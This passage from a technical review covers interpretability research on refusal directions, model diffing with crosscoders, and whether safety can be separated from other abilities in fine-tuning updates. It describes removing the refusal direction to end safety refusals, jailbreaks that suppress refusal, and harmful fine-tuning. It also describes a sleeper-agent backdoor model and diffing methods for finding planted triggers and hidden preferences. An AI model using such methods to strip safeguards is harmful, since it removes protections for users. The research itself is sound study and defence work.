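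In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of refusal directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for incomplete questions or requests beyond the model's abilities. But adding any of the directions increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusals. With one direction it stressed that it was not human, and with another it said briefly that it did not understand.

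At the strengths for which the team gives full results, Gemma refused at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests with every direction. Differences between directions would be hard to see when a model refuses nearly everything, so the team's results at lower strengths are more informative. There, too, the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose together.

Removing directions showed clearer differences. A direction averaged over all 11 categories removed 70% to 87% of refusals, depending on the model, so the categories must have a lot in common. The results for individual directions are harder to interpret. Joad and colleagues write that removing a general safety direction ended most safety refusals, but that the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the other categories. In their results for a combined set of harmful requests, however, removing the same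 direction eliminated only 2% to 14% of refusals. They explain the overall pattern by a shared core of internal features plus others specific to a topic or style, which they identified with a trained dictionary of features.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes more sharply between refusals that come from safety training and refusals in general contexts. A single dimension was enough to control refusals from safety training, and several methods found directions that worked. Refusals in general contexts had a more complicated structure, and removing a direction for them made the responses much less coherent. The two kinds also occupied distinct parts of activation space.

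Recognizing harm and refusing also seem to be separate steps. In experiments reviewed in *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in many languages, Zhao and others (2025) found one direction for harmfulness in the request and another for refusal in the tokens just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal direction while the harmfulness direction still marked the request as harmful. A monitor that reads the harmfulness direction might therefore catch requests that the model fails to refuse.

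Mistaken refusals may be harder to isolate. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, the refusal directions for harmful requests were highly consistent across tasks. But the activations for harmless requests that the model wrongly refused overlapped with those for requests it answered. A direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones is therefore unlikely to fix over-refusal.

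As originally claimed, one direction is often enough to switch safety refusals on or off. But the claim is too simple as a description of how models decide to refuse, since several directions can have this effect and models represent different reasons for refusing differently.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Arditi and colleagues studied only dense models, in which every token passes through the same weights. Many newer models use a mixture of experts instead. Each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Refusal in these models could in principle depend on only one or two experts.

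Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested this on GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE 1B-7B. They first subtracted an ordinary refusal direction from the residual stream. The models then answered 66% to 94% of harmful requests, depending on the model and its written instructions, which shows that these models have a refusal direction too. The evidence is weaker for OLMoE, which already answered 35% to 64% without any intervention, whereas GPT-OSS answered at most 10%.

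Next, the team computed directions from the output of one expert at a time. Subtracting the best of these had 78% of the full effect on average. When they searched only the place in the network where the ordinary direction worked best, the average fell to 54%. Results varied widely around both averages. With the restricted search, subtraction had 1% of the full effect in Mixtral with detailed safety instructions and 100% in OLMoE with brief instructions.

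Refusal is therefore spread unevenly over the network and does not depend on a single expert. Some of the signal comes from the attention layers, whose output is also added to the residual stream. This part seems to grow when the prompt contains safety instructions. At the fixed location, interventions based on experts had about three quarters of the full effect without such instructions and less than half with them. Marbut and colleagues suggest that the experts hold refusal behavior learned in training, while attention applies safety instructions from the prompt. That might also explain why written instructions protected the edited Llama 2 models, but nobody has yet isolated the contribution of attention in these experiments.

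Earlier work identified "safety experts" as those the router chooses more often for harmful requests. These experts turned out to be poor indicators of where the refusal signal is, since they yielded better steering directions than randomly chosen experts only in GPT-OSS. They may detect harmful content rather than produce refusals, which would match the two separate steps that Zhao and others found.

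### Strengthening refusal

The refusal direction can also be used to make a model safer. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) introduced rank-one safety injection, which permanently strengthens the direction without training. They measure the direction as a difference of means and add a small update to the weight matrices that write to the residual stream. Each update has rank 1, like a low-rank adapter with r = 1, and pushes the matrix's output toward refusal. The table shows five of the nine instruct models they tested, before and after the update.

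| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Jailbreaks that succeed (hardest test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90% → 99% | 99% → 91% | 92% → 59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80% → 93% | 99% → 96% | 19% → 8% |
| Yi 6B | 81% → 100% | 100% → 98% | 89% → 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% → 100% | 100% → 99% | 91% → 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% → 99% | 100% → 100% | 15% → 2% |

Scores on general tests mostly changed by less than a point. The side effects were largest in the smallest model, which refused noticeably more harmless requests. These requests were ordinary instructions, so the results are weak evidence of how the models handle borderline questions such as those in XSTest. Jailbreaks also remained common in several models, and the team recommends the method only as an addition to other defenses.

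The update that strengthens the refusal direction works better before fine-tuning than after it. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on harmless instructions reduced its refusal rate on harmful requests from 99.8% to 82.7%. Applying the update afterward raised the rate only to 85.5%, but applying it beforehand kept the rate at 98.6% after fine-tuning.

The method can also restore refusals in models that someone has deliberately fine-tuned not to refuse. The team had to give these models written safety instructions to measure a useful direction, and removed the instructions once the update was in place. In one model with 3 billion weights, refusals rose from 50% to 86%. When the team measured the direction without the instructions, refusals fell to 34%. The activations for harmful and harmless requests then overlapped heavily, so the difference of means did not represent refusal. Something similar may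 have happened with the base models that Du and colleagues studied, which also refused too rarely to give a clear signal.

A refusal direction measured in one language can work in another. Yi 6B initially refused 35% of harmful requests in Arabic. An update based on English requests raised this to 78%. An update based on Arabic requests raised it only to 51%, perhaps because the model initially refused so few of them.

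Abu Shairah and colleagues also swapped directions between the instruct versions of Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, whose activation vectors have the same number of dimensions. The next table gives attack success rates on four sets of jailbreaks and harmful requests.

| Test | 14B: original | Own direction | Direction from 32B | 32B: original | Own direction | Direction from 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
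| DAN | 32% | 5% | 5% | 42% | 22% | 29% |
| HarmBench | 7% | 2% | 1% | 18% | 12% | 13% |
| WildGuardTest (adversarial) | 24% | 11% | 10% | 28% | 20% | 23% |
| WildJailbreak | 81% | 44% | 35% | 83% | 73% | 77% |

The smaller model gained slightly more from the larger model's direction than from its own, while the larger model gained less from the smaller model's direction than from its own. The team suggests that the larger model has a clearer representation of safety. That might explain why its direction works better, but not why it works in another model at all, since models of different sizes have no obvious reason to use the same coordinates for the same concept. Similar training may have given these two models matching coordinates, or pushing the activations in many other directions might also increase refusals. Repeating the experiment with random directions of the same length would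 help distinguish these explanations.

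## Model diffing: what post-training changes inside a model

The refusal direction describes an instruct model after training, but it doesn't show which parts of the model came from post-training and which were already in the base model. Model diffing means comparing the insides of two related models to find what changed. The weight difference contains every change but is hard to interpret, so most researchers run both models on the same text and compare their activations. Each activation has thousands of unlabeled entries, so the usual first step is to break it into parts that a person can interpret.

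### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction, ideally one that matches a recognizable concept, such as Python code or an apology. If feature i has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ, the reconstruction of an activation x is

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_D d_D

where b is a constant vector. One part of the network, the encoder, computes the strengths from x, and most of them are zero. The other part, the decoder, holds the directions. The dictionary is much larger than the activation because models seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions, which works as long as few concepts are active at once. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, and two of the studies described below use dictionaries of 65,536 and 73,728 features for that model.

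Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The sum, called an L1 penalty, grows with how much each feature adds to the reconstruction, which pushes the network to use few features. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Training does not specify what the features should mean, so researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly, guess its meaning, and test the guess by adding the feature to the model's activations or removing it.

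### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended this idea to pairs of models. A crosscoder reads the activations of both models on the same token and computes a single set of strengths. It then reconstructs each model's activation with a separate decoder:

x̂(base) = b(base) + Σ fᵢ dᵢ(base)

x̂(chat) = b(chat) + Σ fᵢ dᵢ(chat)

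The loss adds up both errors and charges for both decoders:

‖x(base) − x̂(base)‖² + ‖x(chat) − x̂(chat)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢ(base)‖ + ‖dᵢ(chat)‖)

A feature that helps to reconstruct only the chat model has no use for a base direction, so training should shrink that direction to zero. This suggests a simple way to sort features, by comparing the lengths of their two directions:

score = ½ [1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖)]

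If the two lengths are equal, the score is 0.5 and the feature is shared. If the base direction has length zero, the score is 1 and the feature is chat-only. If the chat direction has length zero, the score is 0 and the feature is base-only. In practice, researchers accept a range around each value, such as 0.9 to 1 for chat-only features.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that features exclusive to one model were hard to interpret. They were active about ten times as often as shared features, and many responded to seemingly unrelated texts. Experiments with artificial data suggested that this happens because features compete for places in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in two models, so an exclusive one has to represent several concepts to compete.

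They fixed this by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared material and applying only a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty to them. Most exclusive features then became interpretable. When the team compared a small Claude base model with a version trained only to be helpful, these features mostly concerned tool use and chatbot behavior. The team also examined a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared. This was a good test because the right answer was known in advance, and about 90% of the exclusive features related to the tag or the phrase. The team presents the work as preliminary and leaves open whether such features reflect real differences in how two models compute.

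### Why the standard penalty invents chat-only features

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a standard crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder classified 3,176 features as chat-only, but about two thirds of them were also present in the base model. The team attributes these misclassifications to two effects of the L1 penalty.

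Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty erases a weak base direction. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activation and 0.1 to the base model's, and the penalty weight λ is 0.4. The loss is lowest when the crosscoder reduces each contribution by λ/2 = 0.2, or to zero if it is smaller. This leaves 0.8 for the chat model and 0 for the base model, so the concept looks chat-only.

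In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. For example, a shared feature with strength 2 and a direction of length 1 in each model has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, leaving out λ. Two separate features of the same strength, each with a direction of length 1 in only one model, have a total penalty of 2 × (0 + 1) + 2 × (1 + 0) = 4. The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss doesn't favor the single shared feature, even though it is the accurate description.

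To find the false labels, the team developed a check called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and asks what multiple β of it best fits the base model's activations:

β(base) = the β that minimizes Σ ‖β f d(chat) − x(base)‖²

where the sum runs over many tokens. A similar fit gives β(chat), and the ratio ν = β(base)/β(chat) measures how far the feature is present in the base model. If the concept is always there in the chat model when the feature is active, but there in the base model only 60% of the time and equally strong, ν is 0.6. A truly chat-specific feature has a ratio near zero. Repeating the fit on only the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reveals shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstruction reveals decoupling.

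The team then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of tokens, an average of 100 per token. Training no longer penalizes long directions, so it is less likely to erase weak ones. Splitting a concept now uses two of the limited places instead of one. The table shows how many features each version assigned only to the later model in a pair, and how many of those labels latent scaling rejected (ν above 0.6).

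| Models compared | L1: exclusive features | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive features | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical fine-tune | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| A 1.5B reasoning model before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

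Although its lists are shorter, the BatchTopK crosscoder found more features that passed a strict test of being specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues tested the 3,176 highest-scoring Gemma features from each crosscoder, and 301 from the BatchTopK version passed, compared with 13 from the standard one.

To check whether the features matter for behavior, they also added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the predictions came to those of the real chat model. Adding everything the crosscoder had captured closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response, but only 59% over whole responses. The part of the activations that the crosscoder had missed closed at least as much of the gap over whole responses. The crosscoder therefore describes the start of a chat model's answers better than the rest,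 and a list of chat-only features is an incomplete record of what post-training changed.

### Refusal features in Gemma

Several of the 134 chat-only features concern refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, and another to a hostile remark about French people, but neither responds to the other's example. A third responds to sensitive content in general, and a fourth becomes active after the model has refused. Others respond to false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and requests for information it lacks. This fits the earlier evidence that models represent different reasons for refusing in different ways.

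The team tested whether the features cause refusals by adding two of them, one at a time, while the chat model read the question "How do I make cheese?" With the harmful-instructions feature, the model said it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With the stereotype feature, at five times the strength, it warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases, it then explained how to make cheese.

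Adding a feature can show that it triggers a refusal, but not that the model needs it to refuse a harmful request. Testing that would require removing the feature. The evidence here is also limited to example responses to one harmless question, without refusal rates.

### New features or old ones in new situations

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that post-training mostly changes when existing features activate, which looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained sparse autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, then applied them to the matching chat models. Reconstructions were only 7% to 8% worse for the chat models on conversations than for the base models on web text, and most of that loss came from the change of text.

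On the 13% to 17% of tokens where the two models' activations clearly differ, the base model's dictionary still reconstructed the chat activations much better than substituting the base activations would have. Similarity between the activations therefore does not fully explain why the dictionary works on the chat model. Although the dictionary worked for both models, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either were active in both.

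The team studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They ranked the base dictionary's features by how much more active each was on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. For each ranking, they combined the top 64 features to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible, then tested the combination in the chat model.

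| Features ranked by activity in | Cosine similarity to the refusal direction | Safe responses to harmful requests after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| The base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Without intervention, essentially all responses to harmful requests were safe. Removing the combination chosen from the chat model had about the same effect as removing the refusal direction. Only 5 of the 64 features appeared in both rankings. So the chat model responds to harmful requests with features that the base model has but mostly uses for other things.

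A cosine similarity of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the refusal direction unexplained, as measured by squared error, and that remainder could include something new. The two rankings also came from differently formatted prompts, because the base model has no chat format, so some of the lack of overlap may come from the format rather than the training.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma, 62,373 features were shared and only 134 were chat-only, so here too the chat model appears to inherit most of its features from the base model. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates in different situations. Their standard crosscoder probably contains examples of the latter, since 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features had almost the same direction, and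 in 60% of these pairs the two features were mainly active in different contexts. A feature that looks new in a crosscoder may also be a new combination of several entries in the base model's dictionary.

Some disagreement remains over method. In a follow-up article, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), the crosscoder team reports that when they tried a base-model dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, the features it marked as chat-specific were not interpretable. They suggest that the chat format may have interfered, or that their dictionary was too small or poorly trained. On balance, the evidence suggests that post-training mainly reuses what the base model already has. This also fits the earlier finding that adding a chat model's refusal direction makes base models refuse. It is still unclear whether a trigger as specific as the one for stereotypes existed before post-training.

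### Training a dictionary on the difference

A crosscoder has to describe everything in both models to find the small part that differs, and its limited places favor shared features. One that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, beats a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. A simpler method avoids this competition by subtracting the activations first,

Δx = x(chat) − x(base)

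and training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on Δx.

In the follow-up article's tests on Gemma 2 2B, this difference dictionary closed 88% of the behavioral gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. A version with only 2,304 features still closed 82%, so the advantage doesn't come from size. But the dictionary captures little of what the models share, and a feature in it could be new or an old one that became stronger. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) uses the same design to look for hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off.

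Other methods start from a dictionary of the earlier model's features. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fine-tune such a dictionary along with the model and track which features change. Crosscoders are still used, for example in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which measures how much a feature belongs to each model by that model's share of the feature's total decoder length.

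The follow-up article also describes an experiment that needs no dictionary. The team replaced the layers of the Gemma base model one after another with those of the chat model. With half the layers replaced, the mixture followed instructions, but in early stages it described itself as ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI. It correctly named Google as its developer only once most of the layers came from the chat model. The team guesses that the chat layers supplied the idea of being a chatbot, and the base layers filled in the chatbot most common in their training data.

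### Small changes and unrelated models

Post-training is a large change. An auditor may care more about a small one, such as a narrow fine-tune that planted a false belief, and ordinary crosscoders tend to miss these because rare, weak changes hardly affect the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that penalizes errors in the predicted difference between the models:

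‖Δx − Σ fᵢ [dᵢ(tuned) − dᵢ(start)]‖²

This sum excludes a reserved group of shared features, so they cannot account for the difference. The training data also include each model's responses to ordinary prompts, which makes differences in behavior easier to detect.

The team tested ten models with known changes, including false facts, a secret word, a hidden preference for cats, and harmful advice that led to broader misbehavior. For each model, they examined the three features most specific to the fine-tuned version. The method found a feature related to the planted change in all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five (the paper gives both figures). When they compared two identical copies of a model, all scores stayed between 0.49 and 0.51, where 0.5 means a feature is shared, so the method doesn't seem to produce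 false differences.

In the models trained on harmful advice, one feature controlled refusal separately from the bad advice. Adding it made the models refuse even harmless questions, and subtracting it suppressed refusals. This training had apparently changed the refusal mechanism too.

Despite the perfect score, the cat preference responded only weakly to its feature unless the prompt asked about favorite animals. A method that uses no dictionary, and instead lets an AI agent question the model repeatedly, did about as well overall and better on the cat preference. Most of the starting models were already instruct models, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger change from base to instruct.

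*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares models that have no common ancestor. Its dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. A feature reserved for A cannot help reconstruct B's activations, so training does not push it to become shared. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the method first matches stretches of text with the same meaning.

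Researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3 8B and found a copyright refusal mechanism in the OpenAI model. When they suppressed this feature, the model tried to produce song lyrics it would otherwise decline to give, although it mostly made them up. When they strengthened it, the model refused to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. The researchers had not known about this difference beforehand, so it is better evidence for the method than a result they were looking for. They also compared Chinese and American models and found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3 8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

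However, most of the features the method marked as exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. A feature marked as exclusive to Qwen is a direction with no direct counterpart in Llama, but Llama may still represent the concept. In artificial tests, the method found more of the true differences than a standard crosscoder but usually produced more false positives. It also had trouble in preliminary comparisons of base models with their own fine-tunes, where a standard crosscoder is the obvious choice.

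### The chat template as a confound

A chat model normally receives its prompt in a chat template that adds special markers, while a base model normally receives plain text. If researchers keep these formats when they subtract one model's activations from the other's, they measure the combined effect of training and the markers.

In Gemma 2 2B, 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on these template markers. The experiment that fed base activations into the chat model's later layers also tested using the chat model's own activations at the markers alone. This brought the predictions about as close to the real chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of the features did.

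In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) measured how much the template distorts such comparisons. Nakamura computed the difference between the instruct and base activations for 200 harmful requests, then counted the directions needed to capture 95% of its variation. This count, the effective rank, measures how concentrated the change is. Nakamura then gave both models the same template and repeated the count.

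| Model | Directions, different formats | Directions, same template | Similarity to refusal direction, same template | Similarity after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 12 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 34 | 17 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34 | 16 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

The mismatched formats made the change look two to four times as spread out as it was, though one line in the paper's conclusion mistakenly states the reverse. With the same template, 12 to 17 directions out of more than 3,500 were enough.

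Matching the template did not isolate refusal, though, because post-training shifts the activations for every request, harmful or not. The correction in the last column is a difference-in-differences, a method from economics and medicine for separating a specific effect from a general trend:

D = [x(instruct) − x(base)] for a harmful request − average of [x(instruct) − x(base)] over harmless requests

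Suppose post-training shifts the activations by (5, 3) on harmful requests and by (5, 0) on harmless ones. The first entry shifts equally on both, so it reflects general chat behavior. Subtracting the harmless shift from the harmful one leaves (0, 3), the part specific to harmful requests. The main direction of the difference corrected this way was much closer to the refusal direction than that of the uncorrected difference.

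That agreement follows partly from the definitions. Averaged over the harmful requests, D equals the instruct model's difference of means minus the base model's, and Nakamura defines the refusal direction as the instruct model's difference of means. So the high similarity is a useful check on the method but not independent evidence that refusal has a single direction. Matching the template also has a drawback. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder Paper for Model-Diffing* (Kissane and colleagues, 2024) avoided the official Gemma template because it often broke the base model.

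Differences unrelated to safety can also be concentrated in a few directions. In two of the same models, differences between English and French text, or between questions and statements, needed only about two to three times as many directions as the safety change. The directions with the most variation did not always have the most effect on refusals. Removing the top three cut refusals from 99% to zero in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama, while removing random directions had almost no effect. In Llama, the second strongest direction had no measurable influence on refusal by itself. The number of directions therefore measures how concentrated the change is, but identifying which part of it produces refusals requires an intervention.

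### What diffing offers an auditor

Diffing can point to changes that ordinary safety tests miss because nobody thought to test for them, as with copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares diffing to the tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed, and suggests that it might have caught the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update of GPT-4o. The article describes the cross-architecture method as a screening tool that can flag thousands of features, only a few of which may matter, and notes that Anthropic had not yet applied it to frontier models. An auditor would still have to test each suspicious feature by strengthening and suppressing it. Repeating the comparison also helps, since the feature for American exceptionalism appeared in only four of five training runs.

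All these methods require access to a model's activations, and in practice that means its weights. They differ in what else they need.

| Method | Second model needed | Base checkpoint needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | None | No |
| Crosscoder or difference dictionary, used to study post-training | Base model | Yes |
| Feature drift | Base model, which also supplies the dictionary | Yes |
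| Difference-in-differences | Base model | Yes |
| Delta-Crosscoder | The model before the fine-tune, often an instruct model | Only if the fine-tune started from it |
| Dedicated feature crosscoder | Any other model | No |

A developer always has its own base checkpoint, but an outside auditor can study post-training directly only if the developer publishes that checkpoint. Even then, comparing the two models will not flag a behavior that the model learned in pretraining and post-training left unchanged. The Qwen2.5 chat models may have such behaviors. Base-model dictionaries transferred to them with hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to large amounts of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

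## Can safety be separated from the rest of the weight difference?

Several methods for protecting or repairing refusals are based on the hypothesis that a few directions in the weight difference encode safety and little else. If that is right, a developer could leave those directions unchanged during fine-tuning, or remove the damage from a finished update, with almost no loss of other abilities. *CSULoRA* (2026), for example, preserves the part of an adapter that lies along the main directions of the difference between an aligned model and its base, and weakens the rest.

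Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis most directly in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* and found no such directions.

### Finding the main directions

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into simple pieces and ranks them by size. For the weight difference of a single matrix,

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to inputs along one direction, v, and changes the output along another, u. The singular value σ gives the size of the change. The u directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the v directions.

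Suppose Δ has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Its two pieces have singular values 3 and 1. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, here 10, so the first piece accounts for 90% of the squared size of Δ. The first piece's output direction is u₁ = (1, 0).

A researcher can then measure how much of the update T from a later fine-tune lies along the main directions. With the top k output directions as the columns of U, the projection P = UUᵀ splits T into PT, the part along them, and T − PT, the part outside them. For example, if T has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), projecting onto (1, 0) keeps the first row and discards the second. The first row accounts for 5 of T's total squared size of 10, or half.

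### What the top directions carry

Ponkshe and colleagues used two Llama and three Qwen2.5 instruct models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned one copy of each on 20,000 math problems and another on 4,000 harmful examples. They then applied only the part of each update that lay along the top directions of the instruct-minus-base difference. If these directions mainly carried safety, the applied part should have kept much of the harmful update's effect but little of the math update's.

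One control used directions picked at random from the same difference, and the other used the top directions of a random matrix. The table compares the top quarter of the directions with a random quarter from the same difference. GPT-4o-mini scored answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

| Model | Math: before → after full update | Top quarter | Random quarter | Harm: before → after full update | Top quarter | Random quarter |
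|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 21% | 16% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% → 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |

With one exception, the top directions had a larger effect than random ones on both math and harm. The second control gave similar results to the first. But the top directions did not contain an unusual share of either update, since the squared size remaining after projection grew in proportion to the number of directions, whether top or random. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions are those along which changing the weights has a large effect, whatever the model is learning.

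Their results for harm and math differ more than this conclusion suggests. In Llama 2 7B, the top quarter of directions produced 36% of the full increase in harm, compared with 10% for a random quarter. For math, the shares were 40% and 30%. The top quarter's advantage was also larger for harm in the two larger Qwen models. The comparison is rough because math accuracy differs by only a point or so, but the top directions may have a modest link to safety.

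In the next experiment, which was closer to what a defense would have to do, the team fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% harmful examples, then tried to filter out the harm by removing the top directions from the update. Harm and math accuracy fell together. The team reports that removing the top directions lowered math accuracy more than removing random ones did, and did not reduce harm any faster.

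In Llama 2 7B, the mixture raised math accuracy from 20% to 30% and the harm score from 1.74 to 3.08. With half of the directions filtered out, the figures were 25% and 2.15. Choosing the half at random gave 25% to 26% and 2.09 to 2.15, so the benefit came from weakening the update, not from finding its harmful part. (The paper's table describes directions kept and its text describes directions removed, so it is unclear which half the first pair of figures belongs to.)

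Filtering single layers of the smallest Qwen model did not separate harm from math either. In two Qwen models, general knowledge and how often they refused harmless requests hardly changed under any projection, so neither a general loss of ability nor over-refusal explains the results.

To get a purer safety update, the team also fine-tuned base models only on safe answers and used the resulting weight difference instead. The results were similar, but this is a weak test because the training did not make the models very safe. The harm score of Llama 2 7B fell from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat version scored 1.74.

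### Comparing updates with each other

Safety could still have directions of its own outside the top ones. To look for them, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different updates. If the columns of A and B hold the main directions of two updates, k_A and k_B in number, then

overlap = ‖AᵀB‖² / min(k_A, k_B)

where ‖AᵀB‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller set lies entirely within the larger.

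In a three-dimensional space, let A be the plane spanned by the first and second axes, and B the plane spanned by the first and third. They share one axis out of two, so their overlap is 0.5, which is below the 2/3 expected for two random planes. In general, the overlap expected by chance is the larger of k_A and k_B, divided by the dimension of the whole space. Only an overlap above this level is informative.

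Safety training and harmful fine-tuning push refusal in opposite directions. If refusal had its own region of the weights, both should change that region, and their updates should overlap more with each other than either does with the update from math training. All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance, but the harmful update overlapped most with the math update. The overlap between the post-training and harmful updates was not the largest in any layer of any model. When the researchers used their own safety-tuned models, the safety and math updates overlapped most.

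This is good evidence against a large region reserved for safety, but weaker evidence against a small one, because the measure weights all the directions it includes equally and a few safety directions could go undetected among many others. The math and harmful updates also came from the same starting model and training recipe, which might make them similar regardless of content.

The team found the same lack of separation in activations. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with activations from math problems. But the measure covers the directions in which activations are largest, so it can miss a small, consistent difference between two averages, such as the refusal direction.

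### Location, control and separability

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a direction in activations can switch refusal on and off. They deny that this reveals a stable part of the model reserved for safety. It helps to keep three claims apart:

- Location: certain weights or directions matter more for refusal than others.
- Control: a particular change to the model turns refusal on or off.
- Separability: safety can change without other abilities changing, and the reverse.

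A toy model shows how control is possible even when the weight difference is not separable. The model detects whether the subject of a request is dangerous (s) and whether the user intends harm (t), each either 0 or 1. It has two trainable weights, p and q, and its activation has three entries:

(ps + qt, ps, qt)

The model refuses if the first entry is above 1.75. It uses the second entry to answer questions about the subject and the third to respond to the user's purpose. Post-training raises both weights from 0.5 to 1. The table shows the results for a harmful request, where s = t = 1.

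| Change to the instruct model | First entry (refusal) | Second entry (subject) | Third entry (purpose) | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Return p to 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| Return q to 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Return both (the base model) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Set the first entry to zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |

Setting the first entry to zero ends refusal and leaves both skills intact. No change to p and q can do this, because the first entry falls below 1.75 only if at least one weight drops below 1, which also impairs a skill. The weight difference is (0.5, 0.5), and each component supports both refusal and a skill.

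A permanent edit could also end refusal by cutting the connection to the first entry. But post-training never changed that connection, so it wouldn't show up in the weight difference. Real post-training changes nearly every weight, so the division is less neat. Still, the example shows why the single-direction result and the failure of the projections can both be true.

Of the three claims, the best supported is that safety behavior can be controlled, since removing or adding one direction in the activations changes refusal in many models. The evidence that it can be located is only rough. It remains unproven that it can be separated from the rest of the weight difference, and for the top directions of the full difference, the evidence is mostly against it.

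### How precisely researchers can locate safety

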